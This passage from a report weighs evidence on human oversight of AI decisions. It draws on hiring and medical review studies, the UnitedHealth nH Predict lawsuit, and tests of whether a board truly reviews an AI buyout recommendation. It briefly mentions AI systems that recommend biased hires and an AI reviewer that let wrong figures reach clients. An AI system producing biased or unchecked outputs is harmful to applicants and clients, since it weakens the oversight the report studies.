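Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair system showed no gender bias, and those with the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarizes the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

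But these professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and some of their overrides reflected their preferences for certain kinds of applicant. In interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

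Evidence from actual recruiting is more favourable to human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyzed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates, whom recruiters could check or ignore before searching the database themselves. The researchers compared women's chances of selection with men's as a ratio, where 1 means equal chances.

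| Candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, without review | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the AI | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the AI's list after review | 0.79 |
| Found by recruiters' own search after checking the list | 0.88 |
| All contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters chose which lists to check, so differences between the vacancies may explain some of this. The recruiters also worked under unusually good conditions, since Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender and let recruiters look beyond the AI's list. Equal chances are only one measure of fairness, and the researchers did not know whom employers eventually hired.

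Review can also introduce errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgment in 38. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that participants switched to wrong AI advice about 4% to 9% of the time, depending on the group.

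AI advice often improves human work overall despite such lapses. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested it on reviews of uncontested debt claims. AI help raised reviewers' accuracy from 78% to almost 90% on one requirement about the date of the last payment and the legal time limit. Reviewers still tended to rely too much on the AI when it was wrong, though the effect was small.

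*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but the pattern suggests that human review becomes harder to justify as systems improve. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use algorithmic advice, also reports that judges often override the advice but only some of them do better than the algorithm.

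Human review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than they introduce. If e is the share of the system's answers that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers that the reviewer makes wrong, then e × c must be greater than (1 − e) × f. If the reviewer corrects half of all errors and the system is wrong 10% of the time, review reduces errors as long as the reviewer makes fewer than about 5.6% of the right answers wrong. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

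This treats all mistakes as equally harmful, although mistakes in a buyout are not. A board that wrongly refuses an offer may get another, but one that wrongly sells usually cannot get the company back. If a wrongful sale does five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, a reviewer checking the system's decisions to sell could wrongly overturn about 2.5% of the correct ones and still do more good than harm.

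### The UnitedHealth litigation

The outcome of a lawsuit against the US health insurer UnitedHealth depends on whether people or software made its decisions. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) recounts that the insurer covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023, and other patients and families are now also plaintiffs. All the patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people.

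The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth, in place of doctors' judgment. The program compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth disputes that the program makes coverage decisions, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies any liability.

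Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims, but the judge let two contract claims proceed. In its plan documents, the insurer had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The case therefore depends less on the program's accuracy than on who actually made those decisions. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say members paid premiums for a claims review they did not receive.

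Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target for reviewers to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. Reviewers who missed the target risked discipline. If this is accurate, they had little freedom to disagree with the program. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on these employees' evaluations, pay and discipline, on its internal AI Review Board, and on whether nH Predict was designed to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth did not have to produce the program's source code or data.

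The order also covers documents about the savings UnitedHealth expected on these claims when it bought naviHealth, reportedly for about $2.5 billion. A board that buys or sells a company because of expected savings from automated decisions should expect a court to read its forecasts later. An AI system that values such a deal from projected cash flow alone could include the savings but leave out the cost of lawsuits.

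The 90% error rate that critics often cite for nH Predict is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the error rate among the other 99,800 could be much lower. But nobody looked at those denials again, which is a serious weakness in any system that offers human review only on request.

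No court has ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, and as of the September filing the case had not been certified as a class action. Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### What separates review from a signature

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to a person's reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. Reviewers also need to know what they are looking for. In the oversight framework from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the business first writes down the task, the risks and the results it wants. In the paper's hiring example, an AI scores recorded job interviews, and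 the main risk is that it underrates some applicants.

A board's main risk might be selling the company for less than it is worth because of a forecast from people who want to buy it, as in the earlier management buyout. Suppose the AI system in that example only advises, and it recommends accepting the managers' $31 offer. Five tests would help show whether the directors reviewed that recommendation or merely signed it.

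The first is time. In a separate lawsuit, Potter reports, plaintiffs allege that the insurer Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second, which would leave no time to read them. A board should count only the hours after its members have the merger agreement and the valuation. By that measure, Trans Union's directors had almost no time. A committee could set a minimum of, say, two working days between the system's recommendation and the vote, and tell the bidder at the start.

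Directors need independent information, such as an earlier forecast. If they see only what the system was given, more time will not help, because after a week of rereading its report they will still find a sound calculation based on the forecast that the managers lowered. At Jobindex, too, the fairest results came from recruiters who searched beyond the AI's list.

The directors also need to be free in practice to reject the AI's recommendation. They have the legal power, but it is of little use if the chair treats disagreement as disloyalty or if directors expect to have to explain themselves only when they reject the recommendation. The board could agree beforehand that members must justify following the recommendation as fully as rejecting it.

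Directors should record their reasons. US lenders cannot justify a refusal by saying that the applicant's score was too low, and shareholders learn equally little about a sale from "the system recommended it". Each director could write down a rough value and their main doubt before opening the AI's report, then note afterwards what changed and why. This lets others see when directors have deferred to the AI, but it will not stop them from deferring. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also recorded an estimate first and still abandoned 38 correct judgments.

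The last test is how often reviewers disagree with the system. Suppose a lender's AI refuses 10,000 applicants and tests show that 5% of the refusals, or 500, are wrong. If staff overturn only 20 refusals, they have caught at most 4% of the errors. A high rate of disagreement proves little by itself, as the Joint Research Centre's results show, so the lender also has to check whether the reviewers were right.

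A company gets too few buyout offers to calculate such a rate. A board could instead count disagreements over smaller matters, such as the choice of comparable companies or the meaning of a contract term. It could also give directors a practice file containing planted errors, including a forecast lowered without explanation. If they miss most of the errors, the company learns before a real offer arrives that their approval is a weak safeguard.

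### Better review or none

Defenders of human deciders say that weak review is a reason to improve it, and some of the experiments support them. In Wilson and colleagues' study, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that non-experts advised by an AI made fairer parole decisions when they also received an explanation of how fair its recommendation was. These are modest changes to how people work. A board could make bigger ones because it has a large budget for a single decision, but a lender with thousands of applications a day cannot spend two days on each.

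Their opponents would test the system thoroughly and drop the human signature. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, show how much such testing can reveal. They gave fourteen language models pairs of applications for real job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, and each model received 24,024 pairs to test for racial bias. The only model from 2023 invited applicants with typically white names to interview 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Models released from 2024 onwards showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants.

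No recruiter reading applications one at a time would notice a gap of two or three in a hundred. But the tests cover only entry-level jobs and one-word answers, and the results varied between models, so an employer would have to repeat them with its own system after every update. Someone would also have to act on the results, and lawsuits may give them a reason to. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge ordered Workday, which sells widely used screening software, to face class-action claims of discrimination.

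*Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes a rule for when a business may stop reviewing a kind of work. The business should first decide what error rate it can accept without review, then divide three by that rate to get the approximate number of consecutive clean audits it needs. To support an error rate below 1%, it would need about 300. The study also shows the danger of stopping too early. When a reviewer overrated the system that drafted client briefs, 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure, compared with none otherwise. That reviewer was itself an AI model, so the result is stronger evidence about automated checking than about human review.

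A lender could collect 300 audits in a week, but a company that receives one serious offer every ten years would need 3,000 years to collect as many. A supplier could pool data on offers to many companies, but an auditor would still have no agreed answer to whether each board should have sold. The rule works better for tasks that have a right answer, such as checking whether the valuation model calculates correctly or whether the merger agreement bars other bids. A system with a long clean record on those tasks could do them without a director repeating the work, which would leave the board more time to question the forecast and decide whether to sell.
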